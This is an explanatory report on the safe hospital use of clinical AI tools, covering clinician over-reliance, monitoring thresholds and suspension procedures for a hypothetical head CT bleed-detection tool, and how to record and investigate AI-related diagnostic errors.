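The simplest remedy is for clinicians to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI reports that in experiments by Xu and colleagues, both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The physicians resisted wrong advice fairly well overall, so the order seems to matter even for people who know enough to detect the error. Forming an opinion first also makes a disagreement with the AI more informative, because the formula assumes that the two opinions are separate.

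A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, provides some support for warning doctors about doubtful answers. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so these doctors effectively had a second opinion from different software. The warnings might work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because the same case may be difficult for several models.

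Hiding doubtful answers is riskier. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with some of their clinicians, who instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. Their accuracy on the conditions with hidden answers was 55%, compared with 50% when clinicians saw wrong advice and 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level, but clinicians withheld 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Some may have taken a hidden answer to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which answers to hide, which a hospital could not do.

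Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. In a trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none. A hospital should not treat explanations as a safety control unless the manufacturer can show that they help users detect errors.

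The value of training is harder to judge. The doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so they might have done even worse without it. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians who had used decision support tools before were hardly affected when the AI withheld an answer, but they were also older and more often physicians, which may explain the result. Training on a particular tool's known failures seems more promising than a general course, though neither study tested that.

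Inserted test cases would give clinicians practice with errors they rarely see. Airports do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays. The invented tool misses about 50 bleeds a year, so in a department of ten radiologists each would see about five, too few to learn what the misses look like. Adding ten past scans with unflagged bleeds for each radiologist would triple that number. The department should put them in a practice list, because a fake emergency in the live queue could delay a real patient. The trials with planted errors show that such tests can reveal over-reliance, but they did not examine whether feedback from the tests reduces it. A practice list with the AI switched off would also reveal any loss of unaided skill.

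### The case for letting some results stand

If clinicians often accept wrong results and reject right ones, their review might sometimes make care worse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026. They expect AI working alone to outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis, and to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

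The main evidence on human review in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people were better than AI, but adding a person made results worse where AI was better. The disagreement formula predicts that adding a person will make results worse whenever people cannot tell which of their disagreements with the AI they are right about.

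The essay's evidence that AI is already better than doctors is weaker for hospital use. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of it comes from simulated cases. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on separate tasks does not necessarily mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. Two of Emanuel's co-authors also have a financial interest in AI: Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). This is the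 profession's position, but it does not answer the argument that involving physicians may add errors.

In breast screening, researchers have tested partial replacement of human readers on real patients. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The programme detected about as many cancers with half the independent human readings, although 38% more cases went to arbitration. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports removing one of the two human checks but does not show that a hospital could safely remove both.

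The argument for leaving out human review is strongest when the tool answers a narrow question, has proved more accurate than the hospital's own clinicians with the hospital's own patients, and makes errors that someone can reverse before they do harm. The invented head CT tool already sets the reading order without prior approval. Its diagnosis of bleeding does not meet the accuracy condition, because the department's radiologists are more accurate.

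## Monitoring an AI tool and suspending it

A radiologist who notices a wrong AI result can correct it for that patient, but a single error rarely shows whether the tool has become less safe. To find out, the department has to track errors over weeks or months and compare their rate with the one assumed in the tool's safety case. It must also decide in advance who will suspend the tool if the rate is too high, or if something goes seriously wrong before the department has enough data to judge the rate.

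### What the Royal College of Radiologists recommends

The main British advice is *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance by the Royal College of Radiologists that covers radiology and oncology departments but not AI scribes. The college wants each department to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. A local protocol should set out how monitoring is done and who receives the results.

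Monitoring starts with an inventory. Since October 2024, regulations on medical radiation have required hospitals to list any software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The list must give the supplier, product, current version, and the years the hospital installed the product and that version. The college suggests listing other AI devices too. The version details matter most for safety, because without them the named lead could not connect a sudden rise in errors with an update.

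The college groups the measures under "the three Ps": people, process and product. For the hypothetical head CT tool, the lead would check whether staff use the flags as intended, whether the tool receives every eligible scan and returns results promptly, and whether the flags are correct.

Departments choose their own audit frequency, sample sizes and limits, in proportion to the clinical risk and their workload. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies from North America, Europe and Australasia, is more specific. It sets a minimum of one re-evaluation a year, with more where a failure would endanger patients, and calls for continuous monitoring before any tool works autonomously. A tool that orders emergency scans needs re-evaluation far more often than once a year.

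Manufacturers have their own legal duty of post-market surveillance, and the Royal College of Radiologists gives departments a list of questions for checking that manufacturers fulfil it. These include how the supplier detects falling performance, whether it tests the tool again after an update or when a hospital changes scanners, and how it investigates a missed finding that a customer reports. Some hospitals buy several companies' tools through a single platform, and their departments also need to establish which company supplies the monitoring data.

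When the tool's performance changes, the department should discuss the reasons with the supplier, use its existing clinical risk process and review the errors at its learning meetings. A rise in disagreements between the AI and radiologists, or a fall in sensitivity, may lead to closer monitoring, extra sampling or "temporary suspension pending review". In the college's example, disagreements over collapsed lungs rise from 3% to 8% across two audits. The department reviews those cases and monitors the tool more closely, but keeps using it. The guidance does not specify who may order a suspension.

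*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* covers eight NHS radiotherapy departments. Six of them used AI to outline organs on planning scans, but only two of those six reported auditing their AI-assisted work.

### How a tool's performance drifts

An AI tool's performance can drift even when the tool itself is unchanged. In a case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a breast screening service installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography system, and the share of women its AI tool marked for recall tripled to nearly half. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. The service set a new threshold for the tool, which brought recalls back to the expected level while keeping the tool's sensitivity high.

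In the college's other case, the AI itself changed through an update to software that measures lung nodules. An audit ran both versions on the same scans. They gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to alter follow-up. This kind of comparison is quick because it doesn't require the correct diagnosis, but without the diagnosis it can't show which version is better. Members of the Royal College of Radiologists are particularly worried about updates that suppliers don't announce, since nobody would know to make the comparison.

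Experts disagree about whether drift is inevitable. The five radiology societies expect it to degrade AI models over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as a possibility and cautions against overinterpreting a well-known analysis by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. The combinations came from many fields, so the figure does not predict how many hospital tools will get worse. A department can find out whether its own tool is degrading only by measuring the tool's performance.

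### What each signal can show

Missed findings are the most direct evidence of danger, but some audits can't detect them. The simpler audit described by the Royal College of Radiologists checks every X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal. It shows how many of those marks were right, but not how many abnormal X-rays the AI left unmarked. A fuller audit searches all the radiologists' reports for the condition and compares them with the AI's results. This finds the AI's misses unless the radiologist missed the same abnormality, in which case the audit counts the AI's result as correctly normal.

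False alarms accumulate faster. The invented department has 190 scans without a bleed each week and expects 19 false flags. By the method explained below, 32 or more in one week would be a clear warning. Even then, the most likely cause might be a change in the patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers did not test accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated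 radiology AI* warns that too many flags from a tool that looks for brain bleeds can also draw radiologists' attention away from unflagged scans.

Failed and late results are the easiest to count because software can do it, but these counts don't detect wrong results that arrive on time. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 radiology algorithms of its own more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how automatic alerts report technical faults daily and control charts track the number of runs weekly. Runs of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to the MRI images, so the system no longer sent them to the software. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often discovered such failures when a result was missing. Faults outside the AI can also interrupt service.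 In a trial reported in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, the tool was unavailable on about 16 days because of hard drive failures, server shutdowns and the hospital's firewall.

The override rate is hard to interpret. A rise may mean that the tool has deteriorated, that new radiologists have joined, or that staff have lost patience with it. A low rate doesn't prove that the tool is accurate, because overriding it takes effort and carries personal risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule harmless although an AI tool classifies it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and is accountable if the AI was right. Individual users can also distort the figures. At the Mayo Clinic, recorded responses to one algorithm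 jumped because one new user was responding to the wrong tool's results.

An overall figure can hide differences between patient groups. Southwick (2026), in *AI healthcare tools with bias need to be pulled*, reports that Avishkar Sharma, director of AI at Jefferson Health in the United States, wants hospitals to audit algorithms for bias as they would check for contaminated medical products. Small case numbers make such audits difficult. If one in ten of the invented department's bleeds occurs in a patient under 40, collecting 100 such cases would take almost two years. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore leaves large analyses of bias mainly to manufacturers and encourages hospitals to contribute data.

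Pooling figures across hospitals would help with misses as well, because ten hospitals as busy as the hypothetical one would together see 100 bleeds in a week. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a single NHS system through which clinicians could report AI errors and departments would quickly hear of problems elsewhere, though it concedes that this would take time to build. Pooled figures could conceal a fault caused by one hospital's scanner, so each department would still have to check its own figures.

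### When the right answer arrives late

All measures of accuracy depend on knowing the right answer, which researchers call the ground truth. For the head CT tool, the radiologist's report usually supplies it within hours. If the radiologist also missed the bleed, the department may find out only when the patient returns, or never. With cancer, the answer can take years to emerge. For tools that predict deterioration, it may never become clear, because staff treat the patients who trigger alerts. If a patient then stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

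A tool can also look accurate because its predictions reflect what clinicians already suspect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a commercial sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. An alert adds little once a doctor has ordered a test for sepsis, but an audit that ignored timing would still count that alert as a success.

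Software can give an earlier warning by checking one AI with others. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes such a system for tools that detect brain bleeds. It rates confidence in each result without access to the tool's inner workings or the correct diagnosis, and suggests actions based on that rating. In a test on 2,919 scans, its developers found it could improve the tool's overall performance. The approach is promising for scans that nobody will read for an hour, but it will not catch an error that all the models make.

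The problem is worst where no radiologist reads the images, because there are no reports to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has passed as normal. The sample must be large, because even if radiologists found no errors in 300 X-rays, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

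### Setting a limit for the head CT tool

Suppose the manufacturer updates the invented tool, and the new version should miss 5% of bleeds, half the rate in the original hazard log. Even if it works exactly as promised, it will miss more than five in some batches of 100 and fewer in others. A control limit marks the point at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A common choice is three standard deviations above the expected rate, where *p* is the expected rate and *n* the number of confirmed bleeds:

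limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points and the limit is about 11.5%, so 12 misses in 100 bleeds would trigger a review. If the department had kept the old expectation of 10%, the limit would be 19% and it would take 20 misses to trigger a review. A department can therefore overlook a serious decline if its safety case is out of date.

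The limit rarely raises a false alarm, but it is slow to detect moderate harm. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends both a warning threshold and a stop threshold. A warning at two standard deviations, or ten misses, would work like this:

| True miss rate | Chance of at least 10 misses in 100 bleeds | Chance of at least 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 55% | 30% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 99% |

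If the miss rate doubled to 10%, the department would have only a 30% chance of reaching the review limit in any batch of 100. At ten bleeds a week, each batch takes ten weeks, so the doubling would go unnoticed for more than 30 weeks on average. The warning at ten misses is well worth having because the lead would need only an afternoon to look at the missed scans, and false alarms would occur only about once in seven years. Checking the latest 100 bleeds every week, instead of waiting for a new batch, would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

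*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that larger samples made changes in the images easier to detect. It concluded that hospitals with few cases may have to choose between checking often and detecting small changes.

Ten weeks is too long to wait after a serious failure. If a faulty update made the tool miss half of all bleeds, about 50 patients would lose their place at the top of the list before the first batch was complete. The department also needs a short-term trigger, such as four misses in a week. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would reach that trigger by chance about once in 19 years, but a tool that missed half of all bleeds would have an 83% chance of reaching it in the first week.

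Some single events should also prompt a pause, without any calculation. One is the tool attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan, because the same fault could affect anyone. Others are the tool failing to flag a large, obvious bleed, and a patient dying or being seriously injured after a delayed reading. An ordinary miss should not prompt a pause, since the department expects one every two weeks.

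### A suspension procedure

The hospital should find out how to switch the tool off before anyone needs to. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some American health systems now design the off switch before launch. If a hospital can stop the tool only by telephoning the supplier, it needs a contract that guarantees an answer at night. The hospital should also test the switch, because turning off the tool's flags might stop scans from reaching the reading list.

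The invented hospital's procedure uses the roles it has already assigned:

| When | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At once, day or night | Named lead, or the consultant radiologist on call | Pauses the tool for all patients and records the time, version and reason |
| Within 15 minutes | IT staff on call | Remove the flags, confirm that scans still reach the list, and save the tool's results and logs |
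| Within 30 minutes | Named lead or consultant on call | Telephones the emergency department and the senior radiographer, and puts a notice on the reading list |
| Next working day | Clinical director | Confirms, narrows or ends the pause, and informs the medical director, clinical safety officer and manufacturer |
| Within a week | Named lead | Checks earlier scans that the fault may have affected |
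| Before restart | Clinical director for a short pause, oversight committee for a long one | Reviews the cause and the test results, and approves or refuses the tool's return |

The consultant on call can suspend the tool without permission, because an unnecessary pause overnight does little harm and the clinical director can end it in the morning. If proof of a fault were required first, a faulty tool could stay in use while staff looked for it.

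Staff have to know that the tool is off and what replaces it. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer notices a bleed on a child's head scan but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will move the scan up the list. The tool was not designed for children, and the scan waits several hours. When the invented hospital pauses its tool, radiographers telephone a radiologist about any scan that looks abnormal, and emergency doctors mark urgent requests themselves. The alarm for unread scans sounds after 30 minutes instead of 45, and the hospital accepts that this will interrupt radiologists more often for a limited time. The department has 200 head scans a week, or slightly more than one an hour, so it can manage without AI if somebody watches the list.

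A radiologist should first read any scans still waiting in the queue. The lead then checks earlier cases back to the date the fault probably began, or to the last satisfactory check if nobody knows that date. Radiologists have already read these earlier scans, so comparing their reports with the saved AI results will identify most patients whose reading was delayed. It is harder to check whether radiologists also missed bleeds because there was no flag. Two weeks of scans would include about 340 without a flag, and rereading them at five minutes each would take about 28 hours. A random sample would be a reasonable start, followed by a full rereading if it included a missed bleed. If the AI had been issuing results that no clinician read, every affected scan would need to be read.

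Restarting should take more evidence than pausing. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for repeating all the tests done before a model's first use whenever the developer changes it. The invented department can test the repaired tool on its last 100 confirmed bleeds, including the ones that led to the pause, in a day rather than the ten weeks it would take with new patients. It should also include scans without bleeding, or it might approve a version that flags every scan. The tool can then run for a week or two in what the Royal College of Radiologists calls shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians. If the tool fails these tests, the hospital could return to the previous version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends having a plan for this with every update, but the plan works only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

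### Tools that hospitals have stopped

In the best-documented suspension, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported too many alerts. Wong and colleagues confirmed that alerts were rising there at the time. Their study did not follow the patients, so it cannot show whether the pause helped or led to missed cases of sepsis. The case does show that frontline complaints can signal a problem before any formal measurement of accuracy.

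Two algorithms at the Mayo Clinic fell to zero runs, one of which was used to outline the prostate for radiotherapy. A change in the technical systems had cut it off from its images, and the clinician who had originally requested it suggested switching to a model that was already available. The clinic formally retired the old algorithm, which freed computing capacity and reduced the risk of confusing two similar tools.

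Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "virtual care navigator" that advised patients where to seek care. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it recommended urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. City of Hope, a Californian cancer centre, replaced a commercial AI tool for clinical documentation with one it built itself because of security and privacy concerns. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, lists Renown's AI cameras for patient falls among products that hospitals are giving up because patients ignored them or Epic's own software made them redundant.

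Privacy concerns can also lead to a tool's abrupt suspension. An American health care organisation blocked a decision support tool after discovering that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). In England, an NHS trust abandoned plans to try an ambient scribe, before staff had come to rely on it, because of doubts about whether it met NHS England's accreditation requirements, according to HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off*.

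None of these hospitals is reported to have stopped a tool after measuring a rise in missed diagnoses. Hospitals may be catching such problems early or keeping quiet about them. It is at least as likely that many do not measure missed diagnoses, since few departments seem to audit their tools.

### The cost of stopping too soon

Switching off a faulty tool can leave patients worse off. Suppose the head CT tool began to miss four bleeds in ten. It would still move the other six to the top of the list, whereas without the tool all ten would wait their turn. Only the false flags ahead of them would delay the four missed bleeds, so the faulty tool might still do more good than harm if reading order were all that mattered. The balance shifts towards harm if radiologists look less carefully at unflagged scans or emergency doctors are reassured when a scan isn't flagged, and the experiments with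 planted errors suggest that some would be. A short pause is therefore justified while the department investigates, but a suspension lasting months needs better evidence than one week of poor results.

The case for leaving a tool on is much weaker when staff act directly on its output. For example, an AI scribe that starts to omit drug allergies endangers patients who would have been safe with an ordinary note.

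Restricting a tool may be better than stopping it if the department knows the cause of the problem. In the college's hypothetical case, the hospital keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. The Mayo Clinic also restricted an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, after it kept failing on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Cook and colleagues traced the failures to very large images and very thin slices, and the clinic stopped sending those scans to the algorithm while developing a new model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, on a tool used across the US veterans' health service, notes that American authorities have called for investigating such causes, partly to avoid withdrawing algorithms prematurely.

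The effect of suspending a tool depends on how much it was helping. When the Mayo Clinic's artery algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time rose from 19 minutes to 44. Suspending some other tools would make little difference. In a trial at five NHS trusts, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays up the reading list on randomly chosen days. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, across 93,326 X-rays. One of the trusts involved, UCLH (2026), reports that only 172 CT scans were done on the same day as the X-ray, and the researchers concluded that the whole pathway needed redesigning. Until hospitals can act on such a tool's flags, suspending it would delay few diagnoses.

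Some departments may no longer have a practical way to work without AI. Researchers studying NHS radiotherapy ruled out returning departments to manual outlining for a comparison because it was "not feasible". Several of those departments had to replace their software when its supplier, Mirada, left the market. A hospital can lose a tool unexpectedly, so it should practise the manual method often enough to know how many staff it would need to work that way.

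## Recording and investigating an AI-related diagnostic error in the hospital

Monitoring shows a department how often an AI tool fails. When a failure may have affected a patient, the hospital must also find out what happened in that case, starting within hours because some of the evidence will not last.

### When an error counts as AI-related

An AI-related diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or late diagnosis that an AI result, or the way staff handled it, contributed to. Such an error can occur even when the AI was right. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that a correct recommendation can still do harm, for example by leading to more referrals than the clinics can handle.

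A wrong AI flag that a radiologist rejects in time causes no diagnostic error. In its draft standards for learning meetings, the Royal College of Radiologists calls this a near miss, meaning that someone corrected the mistake before it reached the patient. The college also distinguishes an error, where a reasonable body of radiologists should have identified the finding, from a discrepancy, where reasonable radiologists might differ.

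Whether the AI "contributed" to an error depends on what the patient's care is compared with. If the invented head CT tool fails to flag a bleed, the scan stays in its normal place in the queue. The patient may have lost only a few minutes compared with care at a hospital that has no AI, but an hour compared with the service the tool was supposed to provide. The second comparison is better for deciding whether to record the case, because staff have organised their work around the tool. The hospital needs the first comparison later, to assess whether patients are better off with the tool.

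Staff can rarely tell at the time of a diagnostic error whether AI contributed to it. The incident form should let them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether AI was involved, and investigators should determine whether it contributed.

### Six types of error

| Type | Example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result accepted | The tool does not flag a bleed, and the radiologist reports the scan as normal | A later scan or the patient's return, since the AI and the report agree |
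| A right result overridden | The tool flags a small bleed, and the radiologist takes it for calcification | The override record, compared with later scans |
| A right alert ignored | Software warns of sepsis, and nobody responds | The alert log |
| A result that arrives late or for the wrong patient | A flag appears after the radiologist has signed the report, or on someone else's scan | Times and patient identifiers in each system |
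| A tool used outside its intended use | Staff rely on an adult tool for a child's scan | The manufacturer's instructions |
| A scribe that altered the history | Software drops a word from a test result | The recording or transcript, if anyone kept it, and the patient |

According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a patient in England was wrongly told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, after an AI scribe omitted the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Fortune (2025) describes a British general practice that apparently failed to correct an AI tool's factual errors about a patient before they entered the record. Such errors can spread because the next clinician to open the record has no reason to doubt it.

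A case can belong to more than one type. If a radiographer assumes that a tool intended for adults will prioritise a child's scan, the case involves both use outside the tool's intended purpose and mistaken reliance on it. The hospital should record every type that applies, since each may need a different remedy.

The Royal College of Radiologists proposes seven categories for its learning meetings: AI misses, AI false positives, findings the AI caught but the radiologist missed, appropriate overrides, inappropriate overrides, automation bias, and workflow problems. Two of these cover successes, which are useful for teaching. The list has no category for ignored alerts, and the draft does not yet cover generative AI such as scribes, so a hospital-wide incident system needs the broader set of types.

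### Why these errors go unseen

Most safety events never reach a reporting system, whether or not AI is involved. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that over 95% of the events documented in medical records are missing from official reports.

AI makes diagnostic errors harder to detect. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, examined a limited sample of reports to Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) and found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. In one, a new program sent staff so many notifications that they were late to identify an urgent finding. Most of the reports that mentioned AI described it preventing or detecting a problem, such as an abnormality on a scan that a person had missed. Staff may notice AI more readily when it helps. Taylor suggests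 staff may not know a product contains AI, may not name it in the report, or may follow bad advice that nobody recognises as bad until much later.

The state's facilities filed 326,672 event reports in 2025 (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). A handful of AI cases among so many could mean that AI rarely causes harm or that nobody can find the cases, and the reports alone can't show which. National data on devices have a similar gap. In an analysis of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described actual harm and only 4% a near miss. Near misses ought to be more common than harm, so staff probably don't report most of them.

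Faults that stop alerts from arriving are particularly easy to overlook. In a non-AI example from the Patient Safety Authority, a nurse noticed one night that her pager had stopped receiving heart alarms. She tested her colleagues' pagers and found that none worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. If an AI tool stopped flagging scans on a quiet night, staff could miss the failure in the same way.

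When an AI scribe makes an error, the patient may be the only person able to spot it. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, includes several accounts of patients noticing mistakes that professionals had missed. Healthwatch collected 44 accounts through a survey that people chose to answer, so the accounts show that such errors happen but not how often. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes.

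Research studies do little to fill the gap. In the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, only two of 11 studies had planned in advance to monitor adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is now investigating scribes in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that new risks are being identified.

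### What safety leaders told ECRI

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents encountered AI scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into electronic records and chatbots or similar assistants (31% each). ECRI published the results when it opened its reporting network to AI problems.

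We cannot calculate an error rate from the survey because it counted people, and one person may have seen a single wrong output while another saw hundreds. For the same reason, dividing 9% by 31% does not give the share of AI errors that reach patients. Two respondents may also have worked at the same hospital and described the same event. ECRI did not explain in its announcement how it recruited respondents or how many people declined, and those with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. Even in a random sample of 124, a result of 9% would be compatible with a true figure from about 5% to 15%.

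The survey supports the more modest conclusion that some safety leaders know of AI errors that affected care and many cannot tell whether their organisation has had any. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative group, because finding out about errors is part of their job. A hospital whose safety lead is also unsure should not take an empty incident log as evidence that its tools are safe.

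### The first hours

A radiologist who discovers a missed bleed puts the patient's care first by telephoning the treating doctor and correcting any report already signed. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that some electronic records show corrected reports to patients immediately, so the patient may know before the doctor unless the radiologist calls promptly. The radiologist also has to consider whether the same fault could be affecting other patients, which may justify pausing the tool.

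Staff then record the incident. The Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance tells departments to do this in the hospital's existing system, such as Datix software, and to report adverse incidents to the national regulator as well. It defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected the diagnosis or treatment someone could receive. Staff should report whether or not the supplier is involved. This is sensible because a supplier may conclude that its product worked as designed even when a patient has been harmed.

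The definition includes near misses but not every wrong output. The hypothetical tool produces about 1,000 false flags a year and, on the original estimate, misses about 50 bleeds. If it misses a bleed but a radiologist happens to open the scan within ten minutes and treatment is unaffected, a line in the department's own record is enough. Making a full entry for every wrong result would leave little time to investigate the serious ones.

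The Patient Safety Authority asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the report's description, along with the name of the software. Otherwise, nobody searching the reports later will find the case. A checkbox on the form would be more reliable, because a tired doctor may forget to add these details.

### Saving the evidence

Someone should save the following on the same day:

- the tool's version and settings, including the threshold at which it flags a scan
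- the exact images or data that the tool received, which may be less than the clinician had
- the output, including any score or marks
- what each person saw on their own screen
- the times of the scan, the AI result, any alarm, the first reading and the telephone calls, with a note of any difference between the systems' clocks

An investigator needs to know which software version was running on the night of the error, but the department's inventory lists the current version. The two may well differ. In an analysis cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved in the United States had received version updates.

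According to Radiology Today, some companies deliver AI results essentially as static screenshots. These preserve what the radiologist saw but may leave out the underlying score, which the hospital would have to request from the supplier. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), writing in *Radiology*, discuss emerging challenges that include how to store AI results and the medicolegal consequences of storing them.

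Departments also need to record missing AI results, and the Royal College of Radiologists wants them to log when AI was unavailable at the time of reporting. Without that log, an investigator a year later could mistake a flag that arrived ten minutes after the radiologist signed the report for one that the radiologist ignored.

To investigate an error in an AI scribe's note, the hospital needs the recording or transcript, the software's draft and the signed note. Without the draft, an investigator can't tell whether the software or the clinician introduced the mistake. Hospitals should keep the logs of cancer screening tools for years, longer than the six months that the EU's AI Act will generally require.

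### Grading harm, and informing the supplier and the patient

The hospital grades the harm that occurred and should separately record how much harm the same failure could have caused. Under NHS England's guidance, staff record psychological and physical harm separately, a practice that *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* calls valuable. For example, a patient who wrongly believes for a month that they have a nerve disease has suffered psychological harm, even if no doctor treated them for it.

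The hardest part of grading harm is separating what the delay caused from what the illness would have caused anyway. The first grade should therefore be provisional, and a specialist who did not treat the patient should review it.

The clinical safety officer and the supplier need to know about any significant error. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to ask suppliers whether they help customers report to the regulator, for example by providing the device identifier, software version and error logs. It also suggests asking whether the supplier collects incident reports from all its sites and shares them with customers. A hospital could then learn whether others have seen the same failure. A department can also use the college's registry of AI tools to find other trusts with the same product. The hospital should make its own copy of the evidence before the supplier starts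 work, because the supplier has a commercial interest in the findings.

Someone also has to tell the patient, as the duty of candour requires in England for more serious incidents. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that not every discrepancy is an error or calls for the formal candour process. Any explanation should mention the AI in plain words, such as "the software that helps us put urgent scans first did not pick out yours". One patient told Healthwatch that receiving a wrong diagnosis because of AI, and then hearing it dismissed as a typo, was "a very traumatising experience". After a scribe error, the hospital must also correct any letters already sent.

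### One missed bleed as an incident entry

Suppose the hypothetical head CT tool fails to flag a bleed in the early hours of a Tuesday. The radiologist on call finds it 83 minutes after the scan, phones the emergency department and writes the entry before going home. The named lead adds the last two rows later that day.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Late diagnosis of bleeding in the head; AI involved |
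| Patient | Aged 71, takes a blood thinner, fell at home |
| Tool | Head CT tool, version 3.2, standard threshold |
| Intended use | Adult scan from scanner 1, within intended use |
| AI result | No flag, returned at 01:13 |
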